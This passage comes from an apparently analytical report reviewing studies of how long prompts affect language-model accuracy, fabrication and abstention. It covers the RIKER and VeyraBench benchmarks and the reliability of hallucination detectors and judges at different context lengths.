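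The commercial models, which Du and colleagues tested only with spaces, mostly declined less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. But Claude dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of Claude's responses probably didn't pick an option.

### Length or competing text

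Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion that length alone lowers accuracy. (This is not the Liu who was lead author of *Lost in the Middle*.) Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of filler and asked the model for the code. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 96–99% when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to 48–54%. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which does not occur in the model's training, so it is a poor substitute for irrelevant text.

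Blank spaces may also be a poor substitute for ordinary text. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as many spaces. This weakens two of the three kinds of evidence from Du and colleagues, but not the losses with essays, which are ordinary visible prose. Liu's retrieval test only requires looking up a number, whereas most of the tasks in the earlier study require reasoning. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. All five models in the retrieval test were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

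Competing text did hurt retrieval. When Liu filled the prompt with other sentences about secret codes, accuracy on Qwen2.5 1.5B fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Most of the harm came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97–100% with no such sentence and 25–52% with at least one.

The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its prompt. Each token gets a score *s*, and the share of attention on the evidence is

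a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the evidence's score and the sum runs over all the other tokens. This is the temperature formula with *T* = 1, applied to tokens already in the prompt. Thousands of low-scoring tokens add little to the denominator, while a few that resemble the evidence add a lot.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's attention scores were on average 5.83 higher for tokens in passages related to the question than for tokens in a repeated filler sentence. Each related token therefore received about as much attention as e^5.83, or 340, filler tokens. If related passages make up 10% of the distracting text, they receive 34 / (34 + 0.9), or 97%, of the attention that goes to distractors. Accuracy followed a similar pattern. With the context fixed at 128,000 tokens, replacing the first 10% of filler with related passages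 caused 58% of Qwen2.5 7B's total accuracy loss on one version of Natural Questions.

Gao and colleagues also found signs that length matters. They shortened the context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping related passages at 20%, 50% or 80% of the distractors. Accuracy rose as the context shrank, and the curves for the three proportions largely overlapped. Shortening the context removed related passages as well as filler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But the longest context at 20% and the shortest at 80% contain similar amounts of related text, about 26,000 and 22,000 tokens, and the models were more accurate with the shorter one. Length itself therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat once the context contains distractors.

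In *More Documents, Same Length* (2025), Levy, Mazor and colleagues varied the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the evidence about the same. They used 2,417 MuSiQue questions, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which supplied the answer. They removed the other paragraphs in steps and extended those that remained with text from the same articles. Most of the six models scored 5–10% better on F1 with fewer documents, but Qwen2 did about equally well throughout.

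The number of documents cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger models improved with more documents when the distractors were random paragraphs. The retrieved paragraphs are probably harder distractors than the extra text from a few articles. Roig's longer prompts also contain more documents of the same few types, so his curves combine these effects.

For the firm, the most dangerous document to add would be an old version of the same lease with a different rent. Other tenants' leases share only the format, and sentences with that kind of similarity did little harm in Liu's test, although the test measured their effect separately only up to about 2,000 tokens. A model that quotes the old rent gives the wrong answer, but the answer is not a hallucination by the strict definition because a document in the prompt supports it.

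### A dip at 4,000 tokens

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, found that performance did not change linearly with context length. They gave five open models a claim and its evidence and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. The 8,907 claims included 4,000 each from HOVER and FEVEROUS and 907 from ClimateFEVER. The prompts had about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, with the evidence at 11 positions.

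Accuracy generally declined with length. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on FEVEROUS when given only the claims and 76% when given the claims and evidence without filler. With the evidence in the middle of filler, its best score at any length was 53%, close to chance. But accuracy for the two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, was lowest at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 4,000 claims, the 95% margin of error is at most about 1.5 points for one accuracy figure and about 2.2 for the difference between two. The drops in accuracy on FEVEROUS are larger than that. Qwen3 32B was least accurate at 4,000 tokens at all 11 evidence positions, scoring 4 to 11 points lower than at its best length. Qwen3 8B was also least accurate at 4,000 tokens at all nine positions from 10% to 90% of the way through the prompt, scoring 12 to 15 points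 lower than at its best length.

The choice of claims is therefore unlikely to explain the dip, but the filler might. Every prompt, across thousands of claims and 11 positions, used the same Wikipedia article about llamas as filler. Something about that text at 4,000 tokens, such as where it breaks off, could have affected both Qwen3 models. Repeating the experiment with several different fillers, and the same claims at each length, would show whether the filler caused the dip.

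Even if the dip in accuracy is real, it means the error rate rises and then falls, which is the opposite of the U sought in this report. For nine of the 11 positions on FEVEROUS, Qwen3 32B was most accurate at 16,000 tokens, so its errors did not grow with length over this range. The models also had to choose between two labels and could not abstain.

### Newer models

Recent models have become much better at finding facts in long contexts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two facts among unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that needed both. The contexts ran from 10,000 to a million characters, or roughly 2,000 to 200,000 tokens. In 100 trials at each length, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash always scored at least 98%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93–100% up to 700,000 characters. The strongest models make too few errors on a test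 like this to show how their error rate changes with context length.

Longer contexts still lower scores on harder questions. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions about naturally long texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of context length within each task lowered the predicted score by 1.66 points (95% interval 0.83 to 2.49). Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence was scattered but stayed relatively stable when it was in one place. By that pattern, a longer prompt should lower scores less on a question about one lease's rent than on a question that compares clauses across many leases.

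Qin and colleagues compared different questions at different context lengths, rather than adding text around the same questions. Their estimate adjusts for the task, the model, and the amount and spread of the evidence, but it is still an association, not a causal effect.

### Reciting the evidence first

If the surrounding text lowers accuracy, removing it before the model answers should help. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant evidence, then put only the copied text and the question in a new prompt. On GSM8K padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points with no padding, so the shorter context doesn't explain the whole gain.

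GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard long-context benchmark. The largest improvement was 4 percentage points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, and there was no improvement on the easier task at 128,000 tokens. The method depends on accurate copying, because if the model leaves out the right lease, the second prompt no longer contains the answer and the model must abstain or fabricate one.

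Banerjee and colleagues tried a similar idea in a single prompt by asking for the line numbers of the evidence along with the answer. They used a harder test, adapted from the NoLiMa benchmark, in which the question and the evidence have few words in common. Asking for line numbers raised accuracy by 9 to 19 points for Claude Sonnet and Gemini models at 300,000 to 900,000 characters but did not help GPT-OSS-120B. They tested only 16 placements of the evidence and two types of question at each length, so one answer changed accuracy by about 3 points.

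### Wrong answers and abstentions

Most of these studies score only whether the answer is correct. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a search software company, also describes how models fail. It covers 18 models, eight context lengths and 11 evidence positions. For example, one question asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and a distractor gives the best tip from a college professor instead. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the context got longer.

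Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in particular tended to respond that they could find no answer. GPT models had the highest rates and often gave confident wrong answers. Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past chats, both with the full histories (about 113,000 tokens) and with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Claude models had the widest accuracy gap between the two, largely because they abstained more with the full history. In one case, Sonnet 4 responded that the chat did not give the dates of two events, although it did.

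The accuracy lost to padding, P(N), is therefore the sum of two changes:

P(N) = ΔW + ΔU

Here ΔW and ΔU are the changes in the shares of wrong answers and abstentions, respectively. Suppose the firm's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% as the prompt grows, while abstentions rise from 2% to 14%. Wrong answers then fall from 3% to 1%, despite the lower accuracy.

Du and colleagues open their paper with an example of failure in which the model abstains. After 25,000 spaces, the model concluded that it could not determine the answer, even though it had the values it needed to calculate *x*₃. In measuring accuracy, they score this the same as a wrong number.

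Abstentions can make up a substantial share of failures in newer models too. When Banerjee and colleagues put 11 scientific papers in the prompt, five recent models declined to answer 13–18% of the 38 questions that were answerable from those papers, as the prompt allowed. Du and colleagues' MMLU prompt requests only the number of the correct option, whereas the prompt in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) includes an instruction to respond "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information is missing.

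Abstention can also change greatly with context length. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, the share of false-premise questions that Claude Haiku refused to answer rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 70.4% at 64,000 and 89.6% at 128,000, while its fabrication rate stayed flat.

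## Questions whose answers are not in the documents

Padding tests measure only h₁, the hallucination rate when the evidence is present. Questions whose answers are not in the documents, such as the property firm's question about a missing pet clause, measure h₀, the rate when the evidence is absent.

Three recent tests of this kind produced conflicting results. In the first, one model's fabrication rate rose from 7% to 70% as the prompt grew. The second found no fabrications in 5,760 responses, with prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. In the third, four models fabricated answers to between 9% and 27% of the questions, and prompt length made little difference for most of the models.

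### How RIKER makes its probes

Roig built RIKER at the company Kamiwaza AI. RIKER generates documents from its database of invented facts, whereas most benchmarks start with documents and have people or models work out the correct answers. The record for one lease might give the landlord, tenant, rent and start date, and note that there is no pet clause. Templates turn the record into a contract without using a language model, varying the tone, section order and standard wording.

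The names come from shared pools, so the agent who closed a lease also appears in the field report about it and in an employee evaluation. If each document had its own random names, the documents would contradict each other, and questions that combine several of them would have no consistent answer.

The questions come from the same database. There are twelve types: four ask for a fact from one document, six combine facts from several documents, and two are absent-answer probes:

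- **A non-existent entity.** The question might ask for the monthly rent on a lease between two companies that appear in no document. RIKER takes their names from unused entries in the same pools as the real ones, so they look just as plausible. The correct response is "Unknown" or an equivalent.
- **An absent field.** The pet-deposit question is of this kind. The correct response is "N/A" or an equivalent.

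A program scores each response against the database, requiring exact matches for names but allowing for different ways of writing numbers. The same response always gets the same score, because no model is used as a judge. Checking the database is also enough to confirm that a fact is absent, whereas with 600 real documents someone would have to read them all to be sure.

RIKER puts the whole document set in the prompt, with no search program to select passages. Its rates therefore apply to a firm that pastes all its files into the prompt. A firm that retrieves five passages per question would give the model fewer distractors, and its h₀ could be quite different.

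### Fabrication from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

In the larger study, Roig tested all 35 models at 32,000 tokens but, at the longer lengths, left out those with smaller context windows. Roig ran each model on the questions eight times at each temperature. The table again uses each model's lowest rate at any temperature, so a user who doesn't know the best setting would usually see higher rates.

| | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
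|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest rate of any model | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Average of the 11 models tested at every length | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

The lowest rate rises by 7.06 points between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, partly because GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at 128,000, could not take prompts of 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate at 200,000. Its rate was already 7.99% at 128,000, so the change of model accounts for 4.80 points of the rise and the longer context for only 2.26.

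The median model fabricated answers to about 26% of the probes at 32,000 tokens, a rate much higher than the lowest ones. Among the 26 models also tested at 128,000 tokens, the median rose from 26.5% at 32,000 tokens to 30.1% at 128,000.

The clearest evidence that fabrication increases with context length comes from the 11 models that were tested at every length. All of them fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, although a few had lower rates in between. The increases ranged from less than one percentage point to 62, with a median of 9.6. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for more than half of the rise in the average, so the typical model's increase was much smaller than the average increase.

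At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 70% of the questions whose answers were not in the documents, and it correctly answered only 58% of the questions about facts in a single document. Its fabrication rate had doubled between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but that increase gave little indication of how high the rate would be at 200,000.

The study reports percentages rather than counts, but the rates at 32,000 tokens fit a set of 63 questions, each asked eight times, for 504 responses. GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19% would then be six fabrications. A single question that a model always gets wrong would add 1.6 points to its rate, so a difference of a point or two between models could come from one question. The rates at 128,000 tokens do not fit the same number of questions, so part of any change with length may come from using different questions.

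### Finding facts and recognizing their absence

Roig calls the rate of correct answers to single-document questions "grounding" and argues that it is only weakly correlated with fabrication. The most striking example is at 32,000 tokens, where GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same grounding scores, 91.5% and 90.2%, but fabricated answers to 3.4% and 49.5% of the probes, respectively.

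Across all 35 models, however, the link is fairly strong. Models that are better at finding facts tend to fabricate less, with a correlation of about −0.69 between the published grounding and fabrication scores at 32,000 tokens. The correlation is still −0.67 among the 28 models with grounding above 80%, so the weakest models do not account for it. But among the best models, grounding does not predict fabrication well. Twelve models had grounding scores of at least 94%, and their fabrication rates ranged from 1.9% to 28.7%.

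Roig suggests that the difference comes from training, because fabrication varied more between model families than with model size. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about nonexistent concepts, cites earlier work linking fabrication to training that encourages models to answer when unsure. RIKER does not test this explanation, since it compares finished models that differ in many ways.

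Rates also varied widely within model families. At 32,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose with each GLM version, from 1.19% for 4.5 to 7.04% for 4.6 and 16.27% for 4.7. DeepSeek's rate fell from 26.49% for V3 to 6.35% for V3.1.

### A test with no fabrications

*Prompt Design at Scale* also uses invented facts. Its benchmark, VeyraBench, describes 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures with made-up names. Each entry lists a few attributes, such as a guild's founding year, headquarters and number of members. The text comes in four formats (markdown, plain text, prose and tables) and six nominal lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Actual length varies by format, and the longest version has about 374,000 tokens in plain text and 512,000 in tables.

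Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at all six lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, stopped at 128,000 tokens. At each length, there were 20 questions of each of three kinds:

- Recall questions ask for a stated fact, such as the name of a system's star.
- False-premise questions give a wrong value and ask the model to confirm it. One gives a star's width as 500 thousand kilometers, when the text has 412 thousand.
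- Absent-fact questions ask for something that the text never gives about an entity it does describe.

None of the five models fabricated an answer when the documents did not contain one, in any format or at any context length. The 5,760 responses come from only 120 distinct questions, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each model answered each question three times in each of four formats, giving 240 responses per model and context length.

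If a model's true fabrication rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no fabrications in *n* independent responses is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one model at one length, the upper limit is 1.2% if all 240 responses are independent. If a model always responds to the same question in the same way, there are only 20 independent observations, and the limit is 13.9%. The true limit is between the two. The result rules out a rate near GLM 4.6's 70%, but at a single length it may not rule out the 7% to 10% that Qwen3 Next had in RIKER.

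*Prompt Design at Scale* acknowledges that a model that declined every question would also score zero. Haiku was not the only model that declined more of the false-premise questions as the context grew longer. The table shows the share that each model declined.

| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
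| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

These abstentions are needless, because the text contains the correct value. The paper's headline figure of 79–90% applies only to the two Claude models at their longest contexts; the other three models never exceeded 37%. Haiku already declined most of these questions at 64,000 tokens, about a third of its 200,000-token window, although the paper describes the rise in abstentions as happening near each model's limit.

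Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered 98–100% of the recall questions correctly, so at those lengths they were distinguishing stated facts from absent ones rather than declining everything. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku still answered 82–87% of recall questions correctly in three of the formats, though only 38% in plain text. It could usually find a fact when asked for it directly, but it declined to correct a false statement.

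At 512,000 tokens, the evidence that models recognized absent facts is weaker. Sonnet 5 answered only 67% of recall questions correctly in markdown, and three-quarters of its failures were abstentions. Out of 60 questions, that is about 40 correct answers, 15 abstentions and 5 wrong answers. Sonnet 5 therefore hallucinated on about 8% of the questions, but these hallucinations were grounding errors, which are not included in a count of fabrications.

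### The price of telling a model not to guess

*Not All Needles Are Found* measures the effect of an instruction to abstain. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili inserted invented facts about the characters into Honoré de Balzac's novels, which they condensed to different lengths. Each prompt ended with 30 questions: ten about stated facts, ten that required an inference and ten about facts absent from the text.

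The prompts filled between 10% and 100% of each of the four models' context windows, with the inserted facts at ten different depths. One version of the prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. The other added the words "Don't make it up" and a response to use when the information was missing. The temperature was 0.

In the table, faithfulness is how often the model avoided making up an answer when the documents didn't contain one. Extraction is the share of facts stated in the documents that the model gave correctly. The averages cover all ten context lengths.

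| Model and window | Instruction | Faithfulness, average | Faithfulness, full window | Extraction, average | Extraction, full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 million | No | 86.5% | 86.0% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| | Yes | 87.0% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, 272,000 | No | 74.1% | 73.0% | 96.4% | 89.0% |
| | Yes | 89.8% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 72.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 | No | 83.2% | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.0% |
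| | Yes | 82.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128,000 | No | 86.7% | 84.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| | Yes | 91.2% | 86.9% | 98.7% | 97.0% |

Without the instruction, three of the four models were within three points of their average faithfulness when the window was full, and Haiku was five points below its average. These differences understate any effect of length, because the average includes the full window. They are also imprecise, because each full-window figure comes from the same ten questions asked at ten depths. Still, none of the four declined nearly as sharply as GLM 4.6.

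The instruction made a large difference only to GPT-5 mini, whose average faithfulness rose from 74.1% to 89.8%. With a full context window, it fabricated 17 fewer answers per 100 questions about facts missing from the documents, but it also gave 17 fewer correct answers per 100 questions about stated facts. On questions that required an inference, its score fell from 88% to 68%.

If the property firm fills GPT-5 mini's window and asks 100 questions, 10 of them about missing clauses, then at these rates the instruction would prevent about 1.7 fabrications and lose about 15 correct answers, or nine correct answers for each fabrication prevented. Averaged over all context lengths, it would lose about 3.5 correct answers per fabrication prevented. With a full window, the instruction is therefore worth using only if an invented pet deposit would cost the firm more than nine times as much as looking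 up a fact by hand. If half the questions were about missing clauses, the firm would lose one correct answer per fabrication prevented.

#### Caution or better judgment?

A model can fabricate less because it has become better at recognizing absent facts or because it answers less often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, offers a way to separate the two. Its measure of discrimination is

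d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of facts stated in the documents that the model gives correctly, F is the share of facts absent from the documents for which it fabricates an answer, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the theory's simplest form, a model that only becomes more cautious has a lower H and F but the same d′. The table applies the formula to GPT-5 mini's scores.

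| Context and instruction | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths, without | 96.4% | 25.9% | 2.45 |
| All lengths, with | 90.3% | 10.2% | 2.57 |
| Full window, without | 89.0% | 27.0% | 1.84 |
| Full window, with | 72.0% | 10.0% | 1.86 |

Adding the instruction hardly changes d′ when the window is full. GPT-5 mini seems to have become more cautious without getting better at telling absent facts from stated ones. Filling the window lowers d′ by about 0.6 or 0.7 with either prompt. These estimates are rough because H does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions and there were only ten questions of each kind.

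This may explain the opposite failures in the other two tests. If a longer context makes stated and absent facts harder to tell apart, a model that tends to answer will fabricate more, as GLM 4.6 did, while one that tends to abstain will abstain more on questions it could have answered, as Claude Haiku did in VeyraBench. Their fabrication rates would be very different even if both had lost the same ability.

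*Not All Needles Are Found* reports an extreme case of a model becoming more faithful by abstaining. When ten facts were clustered around the middle of GPT-5 mini's full context window, the instruction raised faithfulness from 80% to 100% but lowered extraction from 60% to zero. The model gave all 30 answers to each prompt in a single response, so the drop in extraction may reflect one bad response rather than ten separate failures.

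### Why the tests disagree

Two of the tests included Claude Haiku 4.5. In VeyraBench, it fabricated nothing in 960 responses at up to 128,000 tokens. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, it fabricated answers to about 17% of the absent-fact questions with either prompt. Newer models cannot explain that gap, because both tests used the same model. Permission to abstain cannot fully explain it either, because the rate was about the same whether or not the prompt explicitly gave permission.

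**Plausible answers.** The kind of question is a more likely cause. Both prompts in the Balzac test told the model to give the most logical answer when the text did not state one, and a story contains plenty to base a guess on. VeyraBench is more like a catalog. Every entry of a given type lists the same attributes, so a missing attribute is easier to notice and harder to infer.

RIKER's unanswerable questions seem harder than VeyraBench's. When a lease has no pet clause, a model can take a pet deposit amount from another lease that does. RIKER also has questions about non-existent companies with the same kinds of names as the real ones, while VeyraBench has no questions about non-existent entities. In Roig's first study, the number of leases grew from 10 to 60 between the shortest and longest contexts, which added more near matches. The *Minecraft* results in the section on retrieval also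 suggest that near matches make these questions harder, since models noticed missing answers less often when the search returned closer matches.

**Answer format.** In the Balzac test, the model had to write 30 numbered answers with no explanation. RIKER's questions also come with format instructions, such as Roig's example "Reply with only the number." If a probe about a non-existent lease included that line, the correct response, "Unknown", would break the instruction. Roig does not report which instructions the probes included. *Prompt Design at Scale* does not print its prompt, but many of Sonnet's abstentions read "insufficient information", which suggests that the prompt may have offered that phrase as an option.

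**Reasoning before answering.** Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them check whether a fact is present. In VeyraBench, both Qwen models fabricated nothing even with extended reasoning switched off.

**Newer models.** Model age cannot explain Haiku's results, but it may explain part of the gap between RIKER and VeyraBench. Roig's models were available by the end of 2025, while VeyraBench includes several from 2026. The best evidence comes from an update, *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, in which Lewis (2026), of the research firm Signal65, ran RIKER on newer models. Lewis tested 91 models at 32,000 tokens, 72 at 128,000 and 54 at 200,000, and found that performance on the probes changed less with context length than the ability to retrieve and combine facts did.

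The update's overall scores also limit how often the models can have fabricated answers. Judging from Roig's published scores, about a third of the questions in the larger study were probes. If Lewis used the same mix, the best model at 200,000 tokens, Qwen3.5 397B with reasoning, fabricated answers to at most 13% of the probes, because it got only 4.4% of all questions wrong. The limit for GPT-5.4, which got 4.7% wrong, is 14%. Their true rates are probably well below these limits, because accuracy fell most steeply on questions that combine several documents as the context grew. By the same calculation, a model that fabricated answers to 70% of the probes could not have scored above 77% overall.

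Better models therefore seem to avoid the worst of the rise in fabrication that Roig found, even on the same kind of test. It is still unknown how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the questions and how much from the prompts. Running RIKER's probes on VeyraBench's five models, with and without a line that permits "Unknown" as an answer, would help separate the two. The test would also need answerable questions at every context length, so that a model could not score well just by abstaining.

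## Scoring errors that change with length

Roig's program scores responses against a database and never reads the leases, so a 200,000-token prompt is no harder to score than a 32,000-token one. Real documents don't come with such a database, so the scorer often has to read the same long text as the model. If the scorer's accuracy changes as the text grows, the curve of measured hallucination rate against length can rise, fall or bend even if the model's behavior stays the same.

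### What each scorer has to read

The simplest automatic scorer compares the model's response with an answer key, a list of correct responses, without checking the documents.

A trained detector is a small model trained on labeled examples to classify a statement as supported or unsupported by a source. It needs both the source and the response as input. One widely used detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) from the company Vectara, scores each text from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

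Testers can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, giving it the source, the response and grading instructions. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Galileo's Hallucination Index uses GPT-4o as its only judge.

If the property firm's model invents a pet deposit of $300, a detector or judge must check every page to confirm that none supports it. Many detectors cannot process that much text. The first version of HHEM had a sequence limit of 512 tokens, which Vectara removed in 2024.

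*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hallucination detectors with context windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The 337 test samples averaged about 17,500 tokens, and half of the responses contained hallucinations that the testers had inserted. The smaller window cut off part of 95% of the samples. The detector with that window caught 6% of the hallucinations, while the one with the larger window caught 55%. RAGTruth, a common benchmark for detectors, would not reveal this problem because its longest document has only 2,632 tokens.

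Splitting the source into chunks keeps the input within the limit but makes the detector more likely to miss a hallucination. If it wrongly finds support for the invented deposit in 1% of chunks, and its errors are independent, it catches the invention 90% of the time with 10 chunks but only 37% of the time with 100. Splitting the response makes the detector more likely to flag a supported answer. If it correctly passes 97% of supported sentences, a supported answer of ten sentences passes in full only 74% of the time.

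A judge with a large context window can read everything at once, but it is still a language model, so distractors such as an old version of the lease can mislead it too.

### How scoring errors bend a curve

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of supported answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for measured accuracy that has the same form for hallucination:

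measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the hallucinations the scorer catches, and the second is its false alarms. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Context | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 80% | 97% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Long, with more false alarms | 5% | 80% | 90% | 4.0% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
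| Long, with more misses | 10% | 40% | 97% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

In the second row, the measured rate nearly doubles although the model hallucinates no more than before. In the third, the true rate doubles, but the scorer misses so many hallucinations that the measured rate falls slightly.

When hallucinations are rare, the scorer's specificity affects the measured rate far more than its sensitivity does. At a true rate of 5%, a one-point drop in specificity raises the measured rate by 0.95 points, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.05.

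### Detectors on short and long texts

In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested seven detection systems on about 6,500 examples, half of them hallucinated. The table averages the systems' published accuracy over six sets of short statement pairs and over three sets of summaries of research papers and government reports.

| System | Short pairs | Papers and reports |
|---|---|---|
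| Bespoke-Minicheck-7B | 90% | 56% |
| Quotient Detections | 87% | 61% |
| Azure Groundedness | 84% | 56% |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 81% | 70% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 74% | 91% |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 71% | 77% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 70% | 93% |

Four systems did worse on the long texts and three did better. Quotient Detections and Bespoke-Minicheck check one sentence at a time, and both flagged nearly all the hallucinated summaries. But Bespoke-Minicheck was only 51% accurate on government reports, so it must have flagged nearly all the faithful ones too. Emery and colleagues, who work at Quotient AI, suggest that an isolated sentence loses context, such as who a pronoun refers to.

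The gains on long texts are less convincing. The testers made hallucinated summaries by pairing real summaries with unrelated documents, so HHEM's 91% may mostly reflect an ability to tell topics apart. They also added ten irrelevant chunks to the faithful examples only, which favors any system that tends to judge longer texts faithful. The task also changes with length, from comparing statements to checking summaries. Documents in the summary group average only 439 tokens, so even these results are weak evidence about prompts as long as Roig's.

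*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detection methods only on question answering, using human labels. All six had lower F1 scores with sources above 5,000 characters than with sources below 1,000. F1 fell by 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge and by 0.22 for a fine-tuned detector. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in each length group, so these drops cannot be converted into changes in sensitivity or specificity.

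### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has ranked language models since 2023 by asking them to summarize articles and scoring the summaries with the detector HHEM. The original articles were short, with a median of about 217 words. Even so, Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, found that the open version of HHEM had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of only 65.8% when it scored whole summaries from four human-labeled sets. Guessing would give 50%. The best method they tried without worked examples, a GPT-4o judge, averaged 77.4%.

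FaithJudge gives a judge model other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on the hallucinations in them. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the hardest of the four sets was 84.0%, up from at most 68.8% without the notes. The judge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones, for a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. At those error rates, a model that hallucinated in 5% of summaries would appear to do so in about 17%. FaithJudge also needs people to annotate summaries of every article first, which would be slow for long documents.

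In November 2025 Vectara relaunched its main leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, and still used HHEM to score the summaries. The measured hallucination rate generally rose with article length. Vectara did not publish HHEM's accuracy at each length, so the rise could come from the models, the detector or both. Summary length is another possible cause. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries, which have more chances to contain at least one error.

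The best model had a measured hallucination rate of 3.3%, so the detector could have falsely flagged at most about 3% of its summaries. This is some evidence against a large detector error, but the limit is an average over all lengths, and the false alarms could be concentrated in the longest articles.

### Judges above 32,000 tokens

*LongNovel* (2026) gives sensitivity and specificity separately for sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its 600 test items are summaries of novels and book chapters, and half of the summaries contain hallucinations. The next table uses these figures in the formula to show the rate each judge would report for a model whose true rate is 5% at every length.

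| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 22.9% | 22.7% | 21.1% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 18.9% | 28.1% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 40.7% | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

A model whose performance did not change with length would still appear to have results that follow a U-shaped curve if GPT-5.2-chat were the judge, an inverted U with DeepSeek-v4-flash or Claude, and a steady decline with DeepSeek-v3.

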